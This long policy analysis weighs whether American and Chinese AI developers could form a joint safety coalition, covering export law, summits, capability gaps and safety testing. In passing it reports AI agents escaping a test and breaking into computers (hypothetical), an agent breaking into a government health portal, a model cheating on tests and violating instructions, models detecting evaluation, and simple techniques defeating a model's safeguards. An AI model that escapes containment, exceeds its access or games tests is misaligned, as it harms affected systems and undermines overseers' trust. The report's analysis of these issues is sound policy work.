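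In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed similar safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and disclose more about how their systems work. The overlap with the Seoul commitments would give a joint coalition some common ground. However, the Chinese commitments are also voluntary, and outsiders would learn much more from test results than from a promise to test.

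DeepSeek's and Alibaba's absence from Seoul is therefore hard to read as a refusal to make safety promises. The organisers may never have approached them, or the two companies may have preferred a Chinese pledge to a foreign one. DeepSeek was also much less well known in May 2024 than it became after releasing its R1 model in January 2025.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, went slightly further than Seoul because it included sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that six governments and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and has no deadlines or common limits on risk. China did not sign, but neither did the United States, Google or Meta, so China's absence is poor evidence that it was deliberately excluded. The alert arrangement matters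 most because it would require signatories to share unpublished information with each other.

### Joint work on standards

American and Chinese companies have worked together on AI security standards in at least one body, the World Digital Technology Academy, founded in Geneva in 2023 under a United Nations framework. In September 2024 it announced standards for large language models that address supply-chain risks such as data leaks and model tampering. According to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*, the companies behind the work included Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu from China and Microsoft, Google and Meta from the United States.

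This was real joint work, but it required fairly little of the companies. A Tencent engineer helping to write a rule on tampering has to know how attackers might alter a model and how a buyer could check for it, but does not have to reveal whether Tencent's own model has failed such a check. A company can also help write a voluntary standard and later decide not to follow it.

The CHIPS Act's technology clawback makes an exception for standards work, and China's draft export rules would grant automatic licences for helping to set international standards. Standards bodies are therefore among the few places where American and Chinese developers can meet with little special permission. A coalition that wanted members to exchange unpublished test results would lose much of that protection.

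### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has responded to its limited place in Western groups partly by founding its own group. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

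The organisation's agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so those signatures alone do not legally establish the organisation. China ratified first, through a decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 6 November.

WAICO is open to every state. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed the agreement article by article, finds that the only entry criterion is approval by the Council, WAICO's decision-making body. Western governments are therefore outside by choice. Magliveras suggests that the EU does not need to join because it has its own AI Act, but having its own law does not prevent it from joining. Distrust of an organisation that China designed and hosts is probably a better explanation.

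The Council's voting rules give China no formal veto. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members make a quorum. If all 38 founders ratify, a quorum would be 26 members, and as few as 18 could pass a decision. With only three members, a quorum would be two, and Magliveras warns that a single member could then decide for everyone. This would happen only if the other member present abstained.

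Companies cannot be members of WAICO, so the Chinese government would speak for DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies could give money if the Council agreed, but they would get no vote. WAICO is also not mainly about safety. Dealing with AI risks is one of its four purposes, and the others concern access to AI, development and international cooperation. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training, aligning technical standards and supporting open-source software, but not testing models or collecting incident reports.

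A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, Xinhua reported. WAICO could still become useful for safety if members adopted common standards for the Chinese models many of them are likely to use. But it does not bring Chinese developers closer to American ones, because the governments that oversee OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not members.

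### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The US-led alternative, Pax Silica, is even less of a safety group. Its members cooperate on the minerals, energy, chips and computing facilities that AI needs, partly to reduce their dependence on China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the first seven signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories. The EU signed in June and committed to working with partners on AI and supply-chain security, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The AI Opportunity Statement, a further declaration on expanding access to AI, had 35 signatories.

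China is not a member of Pax Silica, which exists largely to make its members less reliant on Chinese supplies. Washington may use the group to discourage partners from joining Chinese bodies. In August, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post described a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries. According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment and cannot be combined with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China. A US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

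The evidence for this pressure is good but incomplete. Reuters saw the draft and spoke to an official, but could not learn when the letter would be sent or whether officials might change it first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked" documents. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Washington as signalling that countries might have to choose.

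Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both groups. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It wants American investment and technology, and the United States wants its minerals, but China is its neighbour and one of its main trading partners. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) quotes the political scientist Zamir Karazhanov, who doubts that Kazakhstan will stop working with China on AI. Karazhanov thinks much depends on whether Washington makes alignment with the United States a condition of continued partnership.

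The pressure could also reach the safety institutes. At least seven of the ten founders of their network have signed Pax Silica, so Washington may demand a choice from many of the governments that would have to agree to admit China. A technical exchange between the British institute and CAICT would not duplicate anything in an agreement about minerals and chips. But the quoted wording leaves "duplicative" open to interpretation, and a cautious government might check with Washington before starting such an exchange.

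## Whether a safety coalition with Chinese developers is politically feasible

The argument that such a coalition is infeasible has three premises, each of which applies to only some safety work. The premises are that security law bars American and Chinese developers from exchanging what a coalition would need, that any benefit to a Chinese firm would do its American partners too much political damage, and that the two sides trust each other too little for commitments to hold. Any one of these would rule out a coalition if it applied to all safety work.

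### What the Entity List forbids

The Entity List prohibits supplying listed firms with items covered by US export rules unless the supplier has a licence. For most listed firms, those items include software and unpublished technical knowledge, even knowledge that most foreign buyers could receive without a licence. The restriction covers what the listed firm receives, so an American company can generally still buy from it, meet its staff or study its models.

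The rules do not cover published information, including papers and models that anyone can download, or fundamental research meant for open publication. BIS also lets companies share some unpublished technology with listed firms in standards work. It introduced this permission in 2020, after Huawei's listing made American companies wary of standards meetings it attended, and later extended it to other listed firms. The permission mainly covers technology under the lightest controls, and participants must intend to publish the resulting standard.

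### What Zhipu could do with an American lab

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. It said Zhipu's AI research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. BIS presumes it will refuse licences to supply Zhipu, so any activity that needs one is ruled out in practice.

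| Activity | Would the American lab need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu reads the lab's safety paper | No | The paper is published |
| Both attend a standards meeting | Usually not | BIS permits the exchange of lightly controlled technology for a standard that will be published |
| Zhipu receives unpublished test methods | Probably | The methods probably count as technology |
| Both run a joint evaluation | It depends | The answer turns on what Zhipu receives and whether the partners will publish |

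Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and development includes testing prototypes. A lab's instructions for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen would probably meet that definition, but a bare statement that the model failed the test probably would not. The lab could avoid the problem by publishing its methods. Under the rules, a manuscript that its authors intend to make public counts as published even when they send it only to foreign co-authors or reviewers.

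In a joint evaluation, Zhipu and the American lab could run the same public test on one of Zhipu's open-weight models, compare scores and publish them. Zhipu would receive nothing that the rules control. Alternatively, the lab could give Zhipu its private test software and a copy of an unreleased model, and both could keep the results secret because publishing them would help attackers. This second evaluation would reveal more about future dangers, but it would almost certainly need a licence, and the secrecy would disqualify it as fundamental research.

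The list restricts only what goes to Zhipu, so the company could send its own methods to the American lab without a US licence, although China's export rules might apply. Zhipu would have little reason to join a coalition that could receive its methods but not share any in return.

A Chinese developer that isn't on the Entity List faces much looser rules. An American lab would need a licence to send it unpublished technology only if the technology is on the US control list or is meant for certain military, intelligence or weapons uses. Most AI testing methods are not on that list, so US law leaves open a good deal of safety work with such developers.

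But the rules can change quickly. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the government used its export-control powers in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared foreign adversaries could get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A lab that could lawfully share its methods with a Chinese partner one month might need a licence the next, and its lawyers would probably advise caution.

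### The distillation dispute and the science agreement

There is stronger evidence that a coalition would be highly damaging politically. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

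Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, Reuters reported in November. Developers do commonly use it, but the American complaint is about copying a competitor's model on a large scale and against the competitor's terms. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

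The advisory names several firms that a coalition would particularly want as members. If an American company gave DeepSeek unpublished safety findings, critics could point out that the US government had accused DeepSeek of copying American models. The objection would have some substance, because some safety information, such as a lab's methods for spotting suspicious accounts, would also help a company distil the lab's models unnoticed.

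The two governments had already removed AI from their main agreement on scientific cooperation, the US-China Science and Technology Agreement. They first signed it in 1979, and after it lapsed in August 2024, they renewed it that December for five years. The State Department said the new version covered only basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The agreement governs cooperation between government agencies, so it does not stop companies or universities from working together. But Americans who take part in joint AI research cannot cite it as official backing when politicians criticise them.

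### The 2026 summits

In May 2026, however, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing. According to Asia Society, China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that issue. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

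Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese statement called them an AI dialogue and said the next exchange would be "in" November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not use it.

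### The round due in November

There is no public account of a separate November round that gives a date, delegations or a result. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had held technical-level conversations but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

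Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next round of the China-US AI dialogue as scheduled for November and did not indicate that it had taken place. Washington may count the Shenzhen meeting, or the technical talks before it, as the promised exchange. If officials did hold a dedicated round, they have not said what it produced.

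The leaders' meeting produced modest results. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the two countries' 2024 understanding in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to prevent AI risks and should keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan, but for the whole relationship rather than for AI specifically.

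Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that he and China's leader had not defined them. In Shenzhen the same day, he also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

These meetings are still evidence that some cooperation with China is politically feasible. The leaders met even though the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier and spying allegations involving the chipmaker Nvidia were in the news. Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on military decisions. But a president can withstand criticism for talking to Beijing more easily than a company can, especially one that depends on the government for contracts and export licences.

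### Why a government channel is not a coalition

An incident channel connects two governments, while the safety coalition considered here would connect developers. Suppose an American lab's agents escape from a test and break into computers at a university in Chengdu. The lab tells US officials, who judge the incident serious enough to warn Beijing. Chinese officials tell the university, which disconnects its machines. Even though the channel has worked, DeepSeek and Alibaba may never learn how the agents escaped, which they would need to know to contain their own. In a coalition, the American lab could tell them directly.

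Even the channel has no publicly stated rules on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told 央视新闻, the Chinese state broadcaster's news service, that he understood the channel was already running, but neither government's September statement says so.

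Chinese aims for the next round included filling these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the same broadcaster, says there was too little time in September to work out details. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. These are sensible questions, but the last is by far the hardest because neither government is likely to let the other punish it.

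The most promising sign for a coalition of companies came before the September summit. Nikkei reported, according to Stanciuc, that the American side intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. If both governments made that request, a company could cite it to critics, and the Commerce Department could license exchanges that the law now restricts. But the September statements mention no such arrangement, so either the Americans did not raise it or the two sides did not agree.

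Governments would also need experts who can judge what companies tell them. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the officials with authority. In the United States, most of the government's testing expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Leading American developers let CAISI test their models but are not required to, and CAISI cannot block a release.

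CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. If having worked at an American lab is enough to get an official removed, CAISI's staff will be wary of proposing joint work with a Chinese lab.

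Political goodwill can fade before these institutions become stronger. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel ended with the change of US administration. Asia Society mainly blames staffing, because diplomats and White House generalists ran the talks without support from a technical body. That is plausible, though a new administration might have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

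Yuyuan Tantian also quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggests that the state could act first and build trust while the federal government moves slowly. California could host discussions and write safety rules for companies that operate there, but it cannot issue export licences and so could not authorise exchanges that federal law restricts.

### Whether commitments would hold

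Opponents of cooperation have their strongest case against agreements to limit development. A country could agree not to train models beyond a certain capability and then train them in a closed data centre. Outsiders can test a released model, but they learn little from this about a more capable one that the developer has not released. Chinese law also requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese developer might be unable to keep a promise even if it wanted to. American developers are ahead, so they would have more to lose than their rivals if both sides agreed to slow down and only one complied.

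The same reasoning applies to shared knowledge. The leader in a field usually has more to teach, and Chinese firms could use what they learned about testing to improve their products as well as to make them safer. Bessent made a related argument after Shenzhen, that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the lead is the protection, sharing information that narrows it weakens security, even when the information is about safety.

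Each side also suspects the other's motives for discussing risk. Trump called fears of human extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China compete. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called warnings by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports both accusations and adds that the tone has since softened. Together, the accusations are good evidence that trust is low.

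Low trust matters much less for warnings than for promised limits, because a developer that receives a warning about a flaw can check its own model for it. It cannot detect the warnings its rival withholds, though, and rivals will withhold some. 央视新闻 reports that OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026, and that the company noticed in August and told the government on 10 September. If an American company took that long to tell an ally, prompt and complete reports between Washington and Beijing are unlikely. An incomplete channel would still be better than none, unless officials took silence to mean that nothing had happened.

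Supporters of cooperation argue that rivalry is the reason for it. Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CCTV News that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to prevent a nuclear war because neither wanted one. He thinks the same logic applies now because no country wants AI to take over. The two countries set up the Moscow-Washington hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, says the company has discussed a similar "red telephone" for AI.

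Amodei adds that strict regulation of the most advanced AI would require American and Chinese cooperation, but also warns against letting China become the dominant AI power. These positions are compatible because if only American developers accept burdensome safeguards, Chinese developers without them may catch up. A government that worries about losing its lead therefore has more reason to want its rival bound too.

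Some former US officials make a narrower case for safety talks that depends on neither trust nor goodwill. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), they say the talks give Washington insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn about the United States in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

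The argument from common danger works only if both governments believe in the danger. In 1963 few people doubted that a nuclear war would destroy both countries, whereas Trump has dismissed the most serious warnings about AI. The hotline also connected governments that controlled the weapons, while private companies build most of the advanced AI. Hinton's comparison therefore supports a government channel better than it supports a coalition of firms. But it is evidence against the claim that rivals must trust each other before they can cooperate.

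### What is feasible by type of activity

Published research, public pledges and standards work are feasible now, even with Zhipu. They need few licences and little trust, and companies from both countries already take part in all three. But they mostly leave out recent findings that developers have not published.

Government warnings about serious incidents are politically feasible because both leaders have endorsed them. Whether they will work is uncertain until the two sides agree on thresholds and use the warning channel in a real case.

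Whether the two countries can compare unpublished tests depends heavily on the subject. Asia Society considers nuclear and biological risks the most tractable early subjects for technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to gain such weapons. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. It also worked with Anthropic on software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and other American developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum. China's own AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as risks. But the most informative tests contain weapons knowledge, so the two countries could more easily share risk categories and general testing practice than the test questions.

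Cooperation on cybersecurity is much harder, although both governments worry about it and AI agents have already caused security incidents. American officials are angry about Chinese hacking of US infrastructure as well as distillation. Methods for testing whether a model can break into a system are also useful to attackers. The June executive order keeps the US government's cyber benchmark classified. Beijing's draft export controls would restrict AI that finds software vulnerabilities, so a Chinese developer might need permission to share its results. A coalition could still warn of a flaw and explain how to fix it while withholding the method used to find it.

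Joint testing of unreleased models is not currently feasible. Export law rules it out for Zhipu, and the distillation dispute makes it politically unrealistic for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, whether or not an American partner would need a licence. Companies would also have commercial reasons to refuse, since unreleased models are among their most valuable assets.

Binding limits on what developers may train or release are the least feasible. Abiri makes a good case that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. But for the two countries to agree on such requirements, Trump would have to accept the kind of rules he rejected in Shenzhen, and each country would have to believe that the other was enforcing them on its own companies. The two leaders are due to meet again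 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

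## What is lost when Chinese developers are left out

American and Chinese developers cannot currently test each other's unreleased models, and the main Western safety groups appear to have invited few Chinese companies. Their absence matters partly because Chinese models are only months behind Western ones. If they were years behind, a Western coalition would cover nearly every system that could cause a serious accident.

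### How much capability lies outside

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. It takes an open-weight model's score on a capability index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

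Most other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, so estimates that rely on public benchmarks may understate the gap.

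Estimates of the gap in cybersecurity also vary. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, and Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for the older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about six months behind in general ability and only four in cyber.

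All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which could be true in both countries. The estimates are still close enough to support the rough conclusion that a coalition without Chinese members would cover the most capable public models at any given time, but models with similar abilities would appear outside it within three to ten months. They would also come from several companies. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose models are formidable at coding, reasoning and acting as agents.

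### What is known of Chinese safety practice

Leaving Chinese developers out would matter little if they already took the precautions a coalition would ask for. The most detailed Chinese evidence comes from Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models, eight of them Chinese (two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba), nine American and one French, for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and models copying themselves. For most of these dangers it set a "yellow line", an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a "red line", beyond which developers should stop.

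No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Newer models scored gradually worse on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between AI agents.

The laboratory finished testing in July 2025, more than a year before GLM-5.3, so its reassuring result on cyberattacks is out of date. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), uses harder cyber scenarios but omits two of the seven dangers, collusion and biological-chemical risks.

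The developers' own record is weaker. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy elsewhere too. But more test results are becoming public. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that in November 2025 CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, published its security tests of coding models in full for the first time.

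Weak safety practice also exists outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, the American xAI and the French Mistral. Chinese practice also varies between developers and changes over time. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed at low risk over the previous year, while the cyber risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and then fell. A coalition would therefore have something to teach most Chinese developers, and there is some evidence that they can improve.

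### Safeguards that do not reach widely used models

The release of GLM-5.3 shows how much a Chinese developer now does on its own. Zhipu trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August Zhipu warned that the model was so good at this that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, and it gave selected security partners early access. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks.

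These precautions did not work well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published the study for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result. But SaferAI, a non-profit, had found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

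Coalition membership would have solved only part of this problem. American labs protect their closed models largely by controlling access: they can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without Zhipu's screening and monitoring, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. A small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu staff. In some experiments, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model.

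Tse and colleagues think the most durable protection is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. However, a user can still supply the missing information, and researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities. Advice on filtering is probably the most useful thing a coalition could offer a developer of open-weight models, and the developer would need it before training began. Outsiders who test the model after release are too late to change it, because nobody can recall the weights.

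The loss extends well beyond China, because these models are cheap and anyone can download them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on one index, at 60 per cent of the price. A hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Ohio may therefore depend on safeguards that no Western coalition helped to design. Even Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that easy access also has safety benefits, since defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws in their own systems.

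### Missing incident reports and repeated research

Outsiders can test a released model, but they rarely learn about accidents during training or inside the company. Chinese rules may not reveal many of these accidents either. A Chinese standards body issued guidelines for AI emergencies in 2025 that refer only briefly to the risks of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. If a model at Alibaba copied itself out of a test environment, the company might have no routine for telling other developers of similar models.

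The loss is hard to measure because nobody knows how many accidents go unreported. A run of serious software flaws disclosed in October 2026 suggests why reports would help. Lambert (2026) treats these disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). They do not show that Chinese or open-weight models were to blame. Reports from developers in both countries could help investigators find out which models attackers had used and which safeguards had failed. Developers of open-weight models could contribute less because they can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

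Exclusion also wastes some research effort. Within three months of GLM-5.3's announcement, CAISI, Anthropic and the security company Irregular had all tested its cyber abilities, and Zhipu had run tests of its own. A shared programme could have divided this work, but some repetition is useful. Anthropic's findings about a competitor are easier to believe when a government laboratory has examined the same model, and few American officials would accept Zhipu's results without checking them.

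When Chinese developers are left out, the research that never gets done is probably a bigger loss than the effort spent on duplicate work. Tse and colleagues list safeguards that survive retraining among the main unsolved problems for open-weight models. American companies that keep their best models closed have less commercial incentive to work on this problem. Chinese developers have that incentive and the models, but they lack access to any unpublished findings from American labs.

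Published work already passes between China and other countries, which reduces the loss. Shanghai AI Lab ran part of its evaluation on Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, at no extra cost to Britain. Chinese researchers have published papers on how readily AI agents copy themselves and on safer models for designing proteins. Tse and colleagues drew on workshops in Paris and Shanghai. Exclusion mainly prevents the sharing of unpublished findings, including those too dangerous to publish.

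### What open weights reveal about a rival

Even when Chinese developers are excluded, Western developers and governments can learn about many of the best Chinese models by downloading them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw the model complete multistage attacks in some tests and violate its instructions in others. A coalition would want its members to share findings like these, but Irregular made them without the model's developer, Zhipu, belonging to a coalition.

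But outside tests cannot easily establish why a model violates its instructions. The cause may lie in the training data or in how Zhipu rewarded the model, and open-weight releases seldom include that information. None of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla looked at came with a full account of its training data. Zhipu could check whether earlier versions of GLM-5.3 behaved the same way and at what stage the behaviour began, but outsiders have only the versions that Zhipu released.

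Researchers also cannot learn from the weights about accidents inside the company, the results of its private tests or the stronger models it may be training. Even tests of the released model can mislead, because advanced models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, as Tse and colleagues note. If Moonshot or Zhipu decided for business reasons to keep its next model closed, foreign researchers would lose most of what they can now examine.

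Membership would fill these gaps only if members disclosed how they trained their models and what went wrong, which companies in both countries are reluctant to do. A coalition that collected only public safety policies would learn less about GLM-5.3 than Irregular did.

### The fear that caution costs the lead

A developer that delays a model for safety reasons gives its competitors time to catch up. In spring 2026, Anthropic delayed Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and restricted it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Within about five months, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as a model with similar abilities that anyone could download. Zhipu had presented the launch of GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions, arguing that small security teams should have such tools too.

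The delay was still useful because it gave defenders several months to repair those flaws. But the next American developer that considers holding back a model will know that a Chinese company may release something comparable within six months. That makes holding back less attractive and gives the developer an argument against any government that tries to require it.

It is uncertain how much of the pressure comes from China. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its cyber model more permissive in June and that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A purely American coalition would also face this rivalry between American companies. Axios also quotes Pukar Hamal, the head of a security company, who doubts that China has the chips and data to compete at the frontier. If Hamal is right, American developers can be more careful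 than they think. Admitting Chinese companies would ease the fear of Chinese competition only if those companies accepted similar delays and the other members could check that they complied.

### What admission could cost

Admitting Chinese developers to a coalition could give them capabilities as well as safety knowledge, and in cybersecurity the two are hard to separate. Zhipu improved GLM-5.3 by having it practise on simulated hacking tasks. A coalition's test of whether a model can break into a network is also a simulated hacking task. If members shared the full test, including its target systems and automatic scoring, a developer could use it to train a more dangerous model.

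The leading American companies are only a few months ahead, so even a modest transfer could remove much of their lead. Moonshot and DeepSeek already face accusations of one kind of transfer, distillation. CNAS says the Communist Party treats advanced AI as a tool for political control and great-power rivalry, and does not respect the boundary between companies and the military. An American member would therefore have to assume that anything it told a Chinese developer could reach the Chinese state. This is a strong reason to withhold attack methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold advice on stopping a model from helping terrorists, because the Chinese state would presumably also want its companies to follow that advice.

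Wider membership could also weaken the common rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Party's goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It also argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Chinese regulators treat political content as a safety matter. A coalition that needed unanimous agreement might have to accept wording vague enough to cover censorship, or drop the subjects on which members disagreed.

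Open-weight release would be another source of conflict, because Chinese developers would be unlikely to accept a rule against it. On paper, their position is stricter than this suggests. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, since its developer cannot control it after release. They also recommend suspending a release that crosses a red line. But Zhipu helped write these recommendations after releasing GLM-5.3 with safeguards that simple techniques could defeat. If a coalition let such a release pass, its other members would learn that the rules were loose. They would learn the same if it tolerated poor practice at xAI or Mistral, so the case for strict rules supports judging applicants by their conduct more than by their country.

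Decisions would probably take longer in an AI coalition with Chinese members, as they do under ITER's unanimity rule, though direct evidence from AI groups is lacking. American members might have to consult lawyers about export licences, and Chinese members might need Beijing's permission to share a finding. Delay would matter a great deal for a warning about a flaw that attackers were already using, though little for an annual set of guidelines.

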